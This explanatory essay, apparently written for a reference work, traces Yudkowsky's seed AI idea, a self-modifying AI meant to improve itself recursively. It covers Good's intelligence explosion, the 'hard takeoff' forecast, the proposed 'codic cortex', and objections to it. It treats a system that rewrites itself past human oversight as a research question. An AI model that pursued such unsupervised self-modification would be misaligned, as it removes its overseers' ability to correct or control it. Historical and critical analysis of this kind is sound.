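# Seed AI and the claim that a self-improving system would see structure people cannot

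## What a seed AI is and where the idea came from

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that understands its own workings and can rewrite them, so that each gain in ability helps produce the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, brought the term into use in the late 1990s. In 2000 a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set out to build such a system, but nobody has yet built one in the form he described. The idea has outlasted the project, largely because of Yudkowsky's argument that a program would be suited to working on code in a way that people never are. He held that it would notice patterns programmers miss, even while it was weaker than people at most other things, and that each improvement it made to itself would let it notice more.

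### Two definitions

Yudkowsky (1999) gave a short definition of seed AI in a mailing-list post, *Re: AI*. He was replying to Rob Harris, who had dismissed talk of seed AI turning into an enemy of humanity. Yudkowsky said that he had invented the term and certainly wasn't worried about that. A seed AI, he wrote, understands its own source code (the written instructions that make up a program) and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the plan by which its parts fit together. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. He added that this requires self-awareness only in the sense that the program has a model of itself, regardless of whether it has feelings.

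Three years later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements to itself make it better at improving itself. Yudkowsky also added a condition missing from the mailing-list version, which is that the design is useful only once the system has some general intelligence to apply to itself. He called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and devoted most of the paper to the general intelligence that has to come first.

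The definition excludes optimizing compilers, even though they can improve their own code. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also rearranges those instructions so that they run faster. If a programmer feeds such a compiler its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. But the new compiler finds exactly the same optimizations as the old one, so a second round gains nothing. Yudkowsky argues that this happens because the compiler has a limited set of rigid routines that change code without changing the underlying method, so it can make no further improvements once it has applied them everywhere.

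Yudkowsky's example of the next step up is a stack, a data store in which the last item added is the first removed. One programmer might build a stack from adjacent memory cells, and another from scattered cells that each point to the next. The two programs share little code but serve the same purpose. A system that understood the purpose could swap one for the other wherever that helped. In 2002, he thought no existing AI could do this, at least not by working it out for itself.

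Ordinary learning programs are not seed AIs either, because they do not change how they learn. A spam filter improves as it sees more mail, but its learning procedure stays as its programmers wrote it. However much such a program learns, it is limited to what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement, in which a roughly constant improver works on a growing store of knowledge. His example was human culture, which has accumulated knowledge at a growing pace while human brains have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, additions to the store also make the improver more intelligent, and a seed AI by definition improves itself in this way.

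### Good and Vinge

The idea that machines might design better machines is much older than the term "seed AI". The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in an often-quoted passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to his own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

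A machine defined as better than everyone at everything is, by definition, better at designing machines. The argument leaves open how anyone would build the first one and how much better the second would be. Good thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells might hold meaning and memory. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would succeed within the twentieth century.

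Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, took up the argument at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good at length and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw several ways it might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, people joined so closely to computers that they count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, he expected the new intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent successors on a still shorter time scale. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail beyond it.

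In his essay, Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a human one, which he called weakly superhuman, from a mind that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, even if greatly sped up and given a thousand years of experience, would produce anything a human would call insight, and he suspected that someone would first have to rewire the dog. He admitted that the stronger kind of superhumanity was hard to describe, and Yudkowsky's argument about perception is one attempt to describe it.

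Yudkowsky changed the starting point of Good's argument. Good's loop begins with a machine that already surpasses every human being, while the machine described in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) is "initially dumber than human" and improves from there. This makes the project look far more feasible, since people don't have to build a superhuman machine themselves. But Good could infer that his machine would be better than people at designing machines because it surpassed them in general. A machine that is worse than its designers at thinking in general has no obvious reason to be better at designing machines, unless it has some particular advantage at that job. Yudkowsky's candidate was its perception of code.

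### The project, 1998 to 2002

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his design, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in 1998. In May 2000, he announced version 2.0a on a mailing list with the immodest claim that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in nanotechnology, carried the news on its site. Its notice, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, describes the text as a guide to building a general intelligence and to the special problems of one that can rewrite its own source code.

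*The Plan to Singularity* described how to get a seed AI built. Yudkowsky wanted a working one by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He said these were targets, not the most likely dates, and he chose them because he feared that nanotechnological weapons might otherwise arrive first and wipe out humanity. He thought the best existing example of a seed AI was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Because he doubted that any single team could pay for the development of a whole mind, he proposed that volunteers develop the core software in the open and that an industry grow around it by selling AI as a tool for programmers, starting with an intelligent debugger. A nonprofit would fund the prototype and the final project.

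That nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, began in July 2000, and much of the plan was soon out of date. Yudkowsky later added a note explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might allow success with fewer resources than he had thought. The industry might be unnecessary, the institute did not plan to work in the open, and the timeline had shrunk to three stages for a private research team.

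The 2001 text "General Intelligence and Seed AI" set out the theory behind the smaller plan. Yudkowsky (2001) used it as the background for *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length treatment of how to make such a system act for people's benefit. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a mailing-list post from August that year, gives the clearest account of what the team would have done and lists the steps in order.

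The parts of the system would first have to work in isolation. Then they would have to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers would choose in advance, debugging the system until it could produce that thought. Next, the programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, work up to "three" and "four", and then try "number". After that, they would delete the symbol for "three billiard balls" and place the AI in a model world where forming it again was obvious and useful. Yudkowsky guessed that programmers could teach the AI to play tic-tac-toe at some point in this sequence. Rules of thumb that improve other rules of thumb, like those in EURISKO, would run in the background throughout.

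The list belonged to the first of the three stages, in which the AI would work toward general intelligence and any self-modification would be unintelligent. In the second stage, the AI would apply its general intelligence to its own design, and would end by rewriting itself in machine code. In the third, teaching or extra hardware would bring its skills, above all in design, up to human level and beyond. In the same post, Yudkowsky defined a "hard takeoff" as a rise in ability that needs no significant further human input and continues until the system is well past human intelligence. He thought it would probably begin after the AI had a humanlike sort of intelligence but significantly before it matched a human.

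Tic-tac-toe comes well up this programme's list of steps, and rewriting the whole system in machine code comes only a few steps later. Yudkowsky believed that he already knew how to do enough for a hard takeoff. He worried that one might begin earlier, before he had finished the safety work.

In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that the final stage of seed AI would go critical (become self-sustaining) between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This forecast is listed in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions. The archive took it from an Effective Altruism Forum post quoting *Creating Friendly AI*, so the exact wording may not be reliable, but the dates are consistent with the targets in *The Plan to Singularity*. No such event had occurred by 2020.

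Simon McClenahan, another member of the list, had suggested treating "Friendliness" and "Seediness" as separate applications that programmers could add on top of a general AI. In the February 2002 list post *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that about 80% of the effort would go into building general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it Friendly. This guess agrees with the condition in *Levels of Organization*, and it makes self-improvement a small addition to a large system that people would have to build by hand.

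*Levels of Organization*, which Yudkowsky finished that spring, is more careful than anything before it and gives no date. He wrote that nobody had any idea at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast progress would be after that. He expected human programmers to dominate the early stages entirely.

### What became of it

The book containing Yudkowsky's chapter took five years to appear, and by then he had disowned the chapter. On his website he describes everything he dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". In a note written while the chapter was awaiting publication, he says he no longer considers its theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thinks it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He was rejecting his design for an AI, but he does not say which of the arguments about self-improvement he gave up, and on the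 same page he restates Good's intelligence explosion with evident approval. His research aim had become a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying.

The institute changed with him, later taking the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute and turning from building a seed AI to studying, and warning about, what such a system might do. Two of its researchers, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), asked how likely an intelligence explosion was and what its consequences would be. An editor on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, marked the reference entry *Seed AI* as out of date because it still described the institute as trying to build one.

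Meanwhile, other people built capable systems by a different method. Under the 2001 plan, programmers would write a mind component by component, down to the symbol for three billiard balls. Engineers now build large language models by writing a comparatively short training program and running it on an enormous amount of text and code. The resulting abilities are stored in billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. *Levels of Organization* did mention neural networks, the family these models belong to, but only among the standalone tools that Yudkowsky thought might help support the early stages of a real design.

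This complicates any test of his argument. A hand-written AI's ability lies in its source code, so a system that could read code well could, to that extent, read itself. A trained model's source code contains little of its ability, so the model might become an excellent programmer and still have no insight into its own numbers. But it might improve its successors without that insight, by writing better training programs.

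### Regularities, and three separate claims

What a seed AI would supposedly see is regularities. A regularity is a pattern in data, a program or a problem that allows a shorter description, a better prediction or a quicker solution. Take the sequence

0, 1, 3, 2, 6, 7, 5, 4

Most people who meet it cold will see small numbers in no particular order. In binary notation, with three digits for each number, the same sequence runs

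000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

and each entry now visibly differs from the one before it in exactly one digit. (Engineers know it as a Gray code.) The full rule is to copy the list so far in reverse order, add the next power of two to every copied number, and put the result at the end. Starting from 0, this gives 0, 1, then 0, 1, 3, 2, then all eight numbers, and it makes the ninth number 12.

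Someone who knows the rule can describe a million terms in one sentence and say what comes next. They can also compute any single term directly from its position, counting from zero. They write the position in binary, then write a 1 for each digit that differs from the digit to its left and a 0 for each digit that matches it, treating the space before the first digit as 0. For example, position 5 is 101 in binary, which becomes 111, or 7.

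Writing the sequence in binary made its existing pattern easy to see. Yudkowsky hoped for the same effect from a "codic modality", a subsystem that would do for program code roughly what the visual cortex does for images.

His texts run together three claims about what would follow, and they need separate names, which are not his.

The narrow claim is that an early seed AI would see structure in code better than programmers do, before it matched people in general intelligence. *Levels of Organization* makes nearly the same claim, that a mind with "relatively primitive general intelligence" might exceed human programming ability if it had a sensory modality for code. The claim covers only programming, and a fairly weak system would be enough to test it.

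The bootstrapping claim is that the system would implement the improvements it sees and become capable enough to see more, without human help. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a ladder. At each rung, the system can see a certain number of possible improvements. If making all of them lifts it to the next rung, it can see new ones. If not, it stays where it is until a person helps it up.

The broad claim is that a self-improving system would find regularities far beyond human perception in problems of every kind, from physics to finance. This can be true only if the world contains a great deal of structure that people have missed. A sequence of fair coin tosses, for example, has no rule that would help any system predict the next toss.

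None of the three claims guarantees the others. A system could read code better than any programmer and still run out of improvements after a month, as the compiler does after one pass. It could keep improving without help but become excellent only at programming. The broad claim could come true even without a seed AI, if people kept training better systems themselves and those systems found the hidden structure.

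## The view that an early seed AI would see patterns in code that programmers miss

People see well because their ancestors' survival depended on it. In nonhuman primates, about half of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, works only on vision, and the macaque monkey has more than thirty distinct visual areas. Human brains have nothing comparable for code because our ancestors didn't write programs. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky therefore compared a programmer to a blind painter, and then to a painter who has no visual cortex and has to produce the picture one pixel at a time. He thought this was why ordinary programs break so easily.

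An AI need not share programmers' lack of a built-in sense for code. If programmers understood how a visual cortex turns raw signals into objects, they could build the AI a codic modality on the same principles. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, had already compared programming to learning geometry, or rotating a solid object in one's head, without a visual cortex.

Optimizing compilers offer some support for the narrow claim. Programmers once tuned machine-level instructions by hand, but compilers now do most of that work. They have no general intelligence, but they are fast and don't get bored. A person may still do better on a short stretch of code where speed is critical, but it is rarely worth the trouble. A machine can therefore beat people at the lowest level of programming without understanding what any program is for. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently advanced AI could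 apply the same relentless effort at higher levels, such as the choice of algorithm or the overall design. Most objections to his argument are to that extension.

### How a codic modality would work

The model was human vision, as the neuroscientist David Marr had described it. Marr held that the brain builds a perception of solid objects from a flat image in stages, each extracting more elaborate features from the one before. He called an important middle stage the "2½-D" sketch. In a 1999 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that his project needed "2.5D code".

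The first stages of vision discard a great deal of information. The human retina has about 105 million light-sensitive cells, but only around a million nerve fibres leave the eye. The retina's early layers convert raw brightness into local contrasts, and later stages of vision pick out edges, movement and colour, and eventually whole objects. A modality for code would have one advantage over vision, because an AI could have the exact text of a program from the start, whereas much of the visual brain's work goes into reconstructing the world from the light that reaches the eye.

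A seed AI would still need to extract the right features, and Yudkowsky based his idea of which ones on research into colour. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along roughly five to seven dimensions. The eye has only three colour channels, so some physically different surfaces look identical to people. But natural lighting varies along three dimensions, according to measurements under 622 conditions of weather and time of day. Three channels are therefore just enough to correct for the lighting, so that a leaf looks the same green at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense is mainly for recognising the same thing under changed conditions.

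For code, this means recognising one algorithm in two different programs. Yudkowsky's example was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A recursive program finds the thirtieth number by calling itself to find the twenty-ninth and twenty-eighth, and so on down to the first two. An iterative program starts with the first two and adds upward. The programs share little text, but Yudkowsky wanted the AI to perceive them as the same piece of code, much as people see a chess pawn as the same pawn when someone tips it to one side.

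A recursive program for the Fibonacci numbers, written in the most obvious way, takes about 2.7 million calls to compute the thirtieth number, while an iterative one needs around thirty additions. An AI trying to improve the recursive program would have to see both that the two do the same job and that the recursive one is much slower.

*What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list post from May 2000 (Yudkowsky, 2000), gives the fullest account of how the modality would look at a program. Yudkowsky explained that the codic cortex sees code, and does not write it or turn goals into designs. It notices low-level features first, then middle-level ones, then high-level ones, where it might perceive something like modularity or have intuitions about elegance. None of these features is a goal. The AI would notice a feature before it had any view on whether the feature was useful, just as a person perceives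 that a knife has a sharp edge before thinking about what sharpness is good for.

A human programmer, by contrast, reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line, recalls what each line is supposed to do, and builds up an argument that the whole program plays the game. Any step of that argument can be wrong. Unless the program is very small, the programmer soon loses track of the code itself and reasons from memories of what it should do.

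Consider a three-line function that should return the middle one of three numbers:

```
middle(a, b, c)
  1.  if a is greater than b, swap them
  2.  if b is greater than c, swap them
  3.  return b
```

This function returns the wrong answer whenever the smallest number comes last, which is the case in two of the six possible orders, but the bug is easy to miss. Line 1 puts the first two numbers in order and line 2 puts the last two in order, which seems to leave all three in order with b in the middle. The function does correctly return 2 when given 1, 2, 3 or 3, 1, 2. But given 2, 3, 1, line 1 does nothing, because 2 and 3 are already in order. Line 2 then swaps the 3 and the 1, which leaves 2, 1, 3, and the function returns 1. To fix this, the function needs to compare a and b again, and swap them if necessary, before it returns.

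Yudkowsky suggested that a codic cortex might run each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to form a statistical picture of what the line does. Suppose it runs this function on a thousand random triples of different numbers. After line 1, a is smaller than b in every run. After line 2, b is smaller than c in every run, but a is smaller than b in only about 667. The function returns the middle number in those 667 runs, the smallest in the other 333 or so, and never the largest.

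The modality would detect this kind of lopsidedness, as an eye detects an edge. It couldn't tell whether the lopsidedness was a bug, because it doesn't represent what the function is for. Somebody might have wanted a function that returned the smallest number a third of the time. To identify the bug, the rest of the mind has to supply the concept "middle number" and find that the code does not fit it.

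His own example concerned pointers, which are stored memory addresses. A null pointer doesn't point to anything, and a program that tries to follow one usually crashes. Suppose the code has two features: a line follows a pointer without first checking that it isn't null, and every pointer that reaches the line is guaranteed not to be null. A mind that perceived both at once would know that the missing check is harmless.

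Sampling can miss a failure that occurs on only one input, such as one 32-bit whole number out of about 4.3 billion. A thousand random tries have roughly one chance in 4.3 million of hitting that number, so sampling will almost certainly miss the failure unless the hundred special inputs include it. Yudkowsky offered sampling as one method among many, and the post does not describe the others.

Yudkowsky also expected the modality to be hard to build. In a 2002 paper, he named three senses that might suit a very primitive AI, in order of difficulty: one for colliding billiard balls, one for a Go board with a hundred points on each side, and one for some simple programming language. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that a sensory modality for code was unlikely to be attainable in the early stages. These statements are compatible if the first refers to a toy language for teaching and the second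 to the language the AI is written in. But the narrow claim requires a sense for the AI's own language, because a weak AI that could see only toy programs would have no special insight into its own code.

Not everyone agreed that people should build such a sense by hand. Matt Gingell, replying on the list the day after the announcement of "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a", thought the right starting point was a "burbling infant". He would connect a powerful learning system to raw data and let it develop its own representations. If this worked for code, the narrow claim could still be true, but programmers would not need to understand the design of a visual cortex first.

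### Why Deep Blue and compilers do not qualify

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky denied that Deep Blue had a sensory modality for chess, although the IBM machine was superhuman at the game and had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions by following possible moves and replies, which form a branching structure called a search tree. As Yudkowsky understood its design, it evaluated individual boards but extracted no features from the tree as a whole, so it would not detect a pattern that recurred across thousands of positions.

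His other reason was that a modality is useless by itself. The visual cortex doesn't make plans, and its work is useful only because the rest of the brain builds concepts on top of it. Deep Blue could play chess unaided, so it was a complete chess player with no room for a more flexible mind above it. Yudkowsky admitted that this doesn't follow by definition, but he thought it was true in practice because programmers can't make the higher layers genuinely flexible by writing them directly as code.

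For similar reasons, a compiler is not a codic cortex, and neither is a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something people can read. Both analyse code and would share some processing with a codic cortex, just as computer-aided design software shares some with a visual cortex. But neither program passes what it finds to a mind that could form concepts from it. Yudkowsky also said that a spreadsheet is not a budgetary cortex.

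He added that Kasparov has no chess cortex either, just an ordinary visual cortex and extremely powerful concepts about what he sees with it. This is an awkward example for the blind-painter argument, because chess was no more a part of the ancestral environment than programming was, and Kasparov still came close to matching a machine that could examine vastly more positions.

### Speed, introspection and the "AI Advantage"

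In 2002, Yudkowsky listed ten potential advantages over human minds, starting with a sense for code. He described them as advantages of "minds in general", meaning that some possible mind could have them, whether or not any particular AI project provided them. Several would help an AI perceive what people cannot.

One advantage a seed AI would have is the ability to do a long series of simple steps very fast. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a thought that takes less than a second can involve no more than 200 steps in sequence. A computer chip of 2002 ran at about 2 billion steps a second, 10 million times as many. A chain of simple steps that the chip finished in one second would take neurons about 116 days of nonstop firing.

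Sampling the behaviour of code is a job of this sort. Running every line of a fifty-line program on 1,100 inputs, at perhaps ten machine steps per line, would take 550,000 steps. The chip could do that in under a third of a millisecond. At 200 steps a second it would take about 46 minutes, and no person can trace code nearly that fast.

The brain has the advantage in work that can be done in parallel. It has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one carries up to 200 signals a second, and each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain's capacity is 20,000 trillion operations a second. This exceeds the capacity of the 2002 chip by the same factor of 10 million. Yudkowsky accepted that the brain was far ahead in raw computing power, and that an AI might have to use much of its speed to imitate parallel processes. He expected the largest gains in simple,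 routine thinking.

Another advantage is introspection. People can think about their thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and they cannot observe how their brains form concepts, store memories or allocate attention. Computer hardware makes it easy to keep an exact record of what a program did at each step. An AI could examine such records of its own thinking, and with a codic modality it would perceive them. This assumes that the thinking is written in legible code.

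In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called the combination of conscious thought and fast search "the AI Advantage" and illustrated it by imagining Kasparov merged with Deep Blue. When the merged player wonders how to get a queen to a certain square, his mind goes blank for a fraction of a second while a million moves are checked automatically. In a deeper merger, he needs no pause because his perception of each position already reflects a million possible continuations. He might consciously consider a dozen positions, but they would be the dozen most plausible ones five moves ahead.

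Applied to programming, this would let the AI watch large pieces of a program run and understand what was happening at a level between single instructions and the program's overall purpose. Yudkowsky thought debugging would become incredibly easy. More generally, he concluded that an AI with every human ability would be well beyond human level, because it would also have the AI Advantage. With that advantage, an AI with only part of human intelligence might reach human-level performance.

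The example shows how much the combination could add to a player who already has Kasparov's judgement. An early seed AI would be more like a poor player, and it's much less clear what a million continuations would do for someone who doesn't know which ones deserve attention.

The remaining items on the 2002 list have less to do with perception. An AI could add hardware. The human line took 5 million years to expand its prefrontal cortex sixfold relative to other primates, while computing power, doubling every eighteen months, would grow by that factor in 3.9 years. AIs could exchange thoughts and skills directly instead of describing them in words. Computer hardware also has strengths such as perfect copying and very precise arithmetic. An AI would lack the drives that suited the ancestral environment but now get in people's way, and its designers could use ideas that evolution never produced.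 The last item is self-improvement, which might compound the other gains.

### Finer perception against more experience

Any early AI would have far less experience than a human adult, let alone humanity as a whole. In 1998, Yudkowsky argued that perceiving in finer detail could more than make up for this. He believed that giving extra neurons to a mental ability makes a person faster at it and lets them search more widely. He thought the extra neurons also improve what he called perceptual granularity, which lets the person break a concept into its parts almost instantly and learn to work with the parts directly. Skills that apply to the parts are useful in many more situations than skills that apply only to the whole.

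His example was language. Six billion people might know a trillion words between them, but this does not help them if the AI has worked out the concept of a letter after hearing only a hundred words. A mind that treats each word as an indivisible sign has to learn every new word from scratch, while one that has discovered letters can write down any word it comes across, compare words by their spelling, and see that "painter" and "painting" share a stem. With 26 symbols, it can represent all 11,881,376 possible strings of five letters.

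But it doesn't know which of those strings are English words. It could infer some rules from a hundred examples, such as that "q" is usually followed by "u", but nobody could infer from them that "table" is a word and "tible" is not, or what a table is. Facts like these have to come from experience. Finer perception lets a system learn more from the same experience when most of the pattern lies in how a few parts combine, but it helps much less when the facts are arbitrary.

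Programming requires knowledge of both the language and what the program should do. A programming language has a small number of constructions that combine according to strict rules, so it is a promising subject for a mind that is good at working with parts. But no one could learn what a payroll program should do in a leap year by studying the code more closely.

The evidence for the psychological half of the argument is thin. Yudkowsky said he gave it a high probability based on evidence he had seen himself, and that it would be hard to prove formally without further experiments.

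### What the claim covers

Despite these advantages, the 2002 paper makes modest claims about early AI. Yudkowsky used the word "infrahuman" for an AI whose intelligence is basically similar in kind to a person's but substantially weaker. He wrote that such an AI "may excel in a few domains" where it has new senses or other advantages that people lack. He did not predict that it would see more than people do in science, business or everyday life.

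Even within programming, he expected a seed AI to start small. A weak AI would understand only simple elements of a system, or small groups of them, and would need the programmers to tell it what counted as better. It could still be useful for adjusting small details, which people dislike doing. He also pointed out that an AI might become able to invent and test new algorithms without inventing any good ones.

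An AI that perceived code brilliantly might apply that ability to other fields by restating questions about engineering or money as questions about programs. Schoon (2001), in *Codic Cortex*, quotes a doubt about this from Anders Sandberg, who was discussing a proposal to turn general problems into questions about whether a given program ever stops. Sandberg asked how anyone would do that for "How do I build a nanoassembler?" and guessed that the total amount of work often stays the same, because translating the problem takes as much work as the algorithm saves. Answering a question about the physical world also requires facts about the physical world, which perceiving code does not provide.

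### What would the module do?

Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, raised the first serious challenge two days after Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a. He wrote that he had never understood the idea, and that it reminded him of the "watchmakers" in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's science fiction novels, animals that improve machines by instinct. On a human ship, they rebuild a coffee maker to make the best coffee imaginable, although they have never tasted coffee. Finney found this impossible to believe, since improving a device requires knowing what it is for. An unintelligent piece of a mind could make small local improvements to code, but compilers could do that already. He asked what more such a piece would do, and how.

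Michael Wiik replied that the watchmakers could make tiny adjustments and watch how the humans responded. This is a fair answer for coffee, where somebody can taste each cup. But it concedes most of Finney's point, because the improvement then comes from trial and error, judged by human reactions, rather than from any special insight into coffee makers.

Dan Fabulich answered that the module would do only part of the work and that the rest of the mind would give it tasks. He quoted Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence consists of many parts with different jobs, so the AI could improve one part at its particular job, such as retrieving memories, instead of facing the vague task of making itself more intelligent. This gives the module a goal, but only if the rest of the mind already understands what each part is for. Another participant asked how the machine would decide which changes were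 improvements, a question that having a codic cortex does not make easier.

When Finney asked again what exactly the module would do and how intelligent it would be, he got conflicting answers. Fabulich thought it would write code to specifications supplied by the rest of the AI, as paid programmers do for people. Gingell said this sounded more like a compiler's job. Three days later, Yudkowsky posted about a cortex that sees code but does not write it.

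The most concrete answer was Billy Brown's. Imagine, Brown wrote, an AI that programs as people do, with conscious thought at every step. Now replace those steps one at a time with specialised software:

- a system for modelling software components, in place of a visual imagination suited to physical objects
- a converter that turns machine code directly into the AI's own representations
- a library of code generators for common tasks, which the AI can extend
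- a few gigabytes of reliable memory holding the exact behaviour of every development tool
- a short-term memory with room for more than the five to seven items that people can manage
- a system that evolves pieces of software by variation and selection

Each change would help a little. By the end, the AI would be writing machine code too complex for people to understand, and writing it several orders of magnitude faster than at the start.

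Brown's account shows how the project could proceed without a single great leap. However, his AI starts as the equal of a human programmer, already writing "human-like source code at a human-like rate", so the account doesn't support the claim that a much weaker mind could win. Human programmers can also use several of the same tools, especially code generators, so part of the AI's advantage would disappear once people had them.

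### Is programming separable from general intelligence?

The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* grants that the blind-painter analysis is appealing but rejects it. The post describes programming as "AI-complete", meaning that fully automating it would require solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence. Earlier researchers had tried to build systems that would turn an ordinary written specification into a program. According to one veteran of that work, it failed because the machine could not understand the specification without general intelligence. If programming requires the whole mind, one specialised organ is unlikely to be much better at it than the whole mind is at everything else.

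Computers have an advantage in the low-level part of programming, which is largely bookkeeping. According to the Foresight Institute post, this advantage does not extend to the hard part, which is inventing new concepts and representations and understanding the program's subject matter. To improve itself significantly, an AI would also need to outperform many of the world's cleverest people, each of whom had spent a career on one of the thousands of techniques that go into an AI.

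Even freedom from boredom might not be an advantage. The post opens with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of lines of working code a day until he learned about loops, which make the computer repeat an instruction without the programmer having to write it out each time. Boredom leads people to automate repetitive work, and a mind that never felt it might keep doing that work manually.

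A defender of the narrow claim can reply that Yudkowsky always proposed a codic modality with a general intelligence behind it. He thought a relatively primitive intelligence might be enough, because the modality would make many programming problems easier. Human vision works somewhat like this. Engineers failed for decades to work out the calculations needed to recognise a cup from any angle, but a toddler can do it because the visual system does the hard part before conscious thought begins.

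This answers the objection for problems that can be solved from the structure of the code, such as the faulty function above, but not for problems that depend on what the code is about. The 2002 paper doesn't estimate how much of programming falls into each group.

Since the post was written, engineers have trained language models to write programs without a theory of how programming works. This weakens the post's argument that people would need such a theory before they could build an AI that programs. Researchers have begun to test the separate question of whether these models understand the programs they write better than programmers do.

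### Can practice do the work of a sense?

Another objection is that the blind-painter comparison underestimates how much painting depends on practice rather than on the senses. Most sighted people paint badly, and an artist's eye for colour and shape comes from years of training. Likewise, most people who enjoy a song could not name its harmonies. Computers also produce convincing pictures of imaginary landscapes pixel by pixel, with no visual cortex. If skill matters this much, a good programmer may have all the perception that programming requires.

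The natural reply is that the artist's training builds on a working visual system, which practice could not replace, and that programmers have no equivalent system to train.

Comparing a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex goes too far, because people can use brain systems for tasks they did not evolve to do. Humans did not evolve to read, yet practised readers recognise printed words at a glance, almost involuntarily. Yudkowsky himself cited evidence from brain injuries that the system people use to recognise faces also helps them acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise. An experienced programmer who glances at a page of code and feels that something is wrong may be using the same capacity. If so, the programmer is more like a painter with poor eyesight. An AI with a real sense for code could still have an advantage, but a smaller one than the metaphor implies.

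### Is code regular enough to perceive?

The most technical objection is that code may be unsuited to perception. Perception works by discarding detail, which is safe because the physical world is full of repetition. One patch of a painted wall is much like the next, so the brain can treat the whole wall as a single surface. Good programmers try to remove repetition from their code, and changing a single character may make a working program crash or let an intruder in. A system that perceived code might therefore have no detail it could safely discard.

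One answer is that people already think about code in compressed form. Somebody who recognises the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient method of finding prime numbers by crossing out multiples, can remember the whole program as "finds primes" and forget the rest. A LessWrong post, *Sensory modality for code*, compares this to the vision system of a soccer-playing robot. The system looks for unusual pixels, groups those of the same colour into shapes, combines the shapes into objects, locates the objects on the field, and tracks them as they move. It doesn't pass the texture of the other robots to the part that plans, because planning doesn't require it. For code, the post suggests enclosing groups of instructions in a "black box" labelled with what they do, then enclosing groups of boxes in larger boxes. The difficulty, according to the post, is finding the right label, which has to state the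 instructions' function and leave out their form, so a shorter description of the instructions isn't enough.

A wrong label for a piece of code is worse than no label. A defective sieve looks almost exactly like a correct one, and a malicious programmer can write code that appears to do one thing but does another. A glance gives only an impression of what a program does, which someone still has to check. Sampling the program's behaviour would make a wrong label easier to catch. It would expose the faulty three-number function immediately, but could easily miss hidden behaviour triggered by one input in four billion.

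A seed AI also could not, even in theory, always tell whether two programs are versions of the same algorithm. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Many other questions about what programs do are undecidable in the same way, including whether two programs always give the same output.

Yudkowsky wrote that a codic modality able to analyse every possible program equally well would probably be a design mistake. In human vision, only the rods and cones work on every possible pattern of light. The later stages rely on the regularities of ordinary scenes and could not interpret random static. A codic modality would likewise work only on the orderly programs that an AI was likely to encounter. Code that people write for others to maintain is orderly in this way, and a young seed AI's own code would be of that kind.

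Brown expected a mature system to write machine code too complex for people to understand. A sensory modality that relied on the habits of human programmers would be least reliable on such code. The AI would have to keep its new code orderly enough to perceive, or rebuild the modality as its coding style changed.

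## The view that each improvement would make the next one visible

Even with a perfect codic modality, a seed AI would see only a limited number of ways to improve itself. The bootstrapping claim is that making those improvements would let it see others. Yudkowsky argued for this with a simple feedback model in 1998 and a more cautious account in 2002.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

*Singularity Analysis*, which Yudkowsky announced on a mailing list in September 1998, presents a model relating an AI's power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing capacity the AI runs on, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both, and it includes skill at optimising code. So a gain in intelligence lets the AI make its own code more efficient, which gives it more intelligence on the same hardware.

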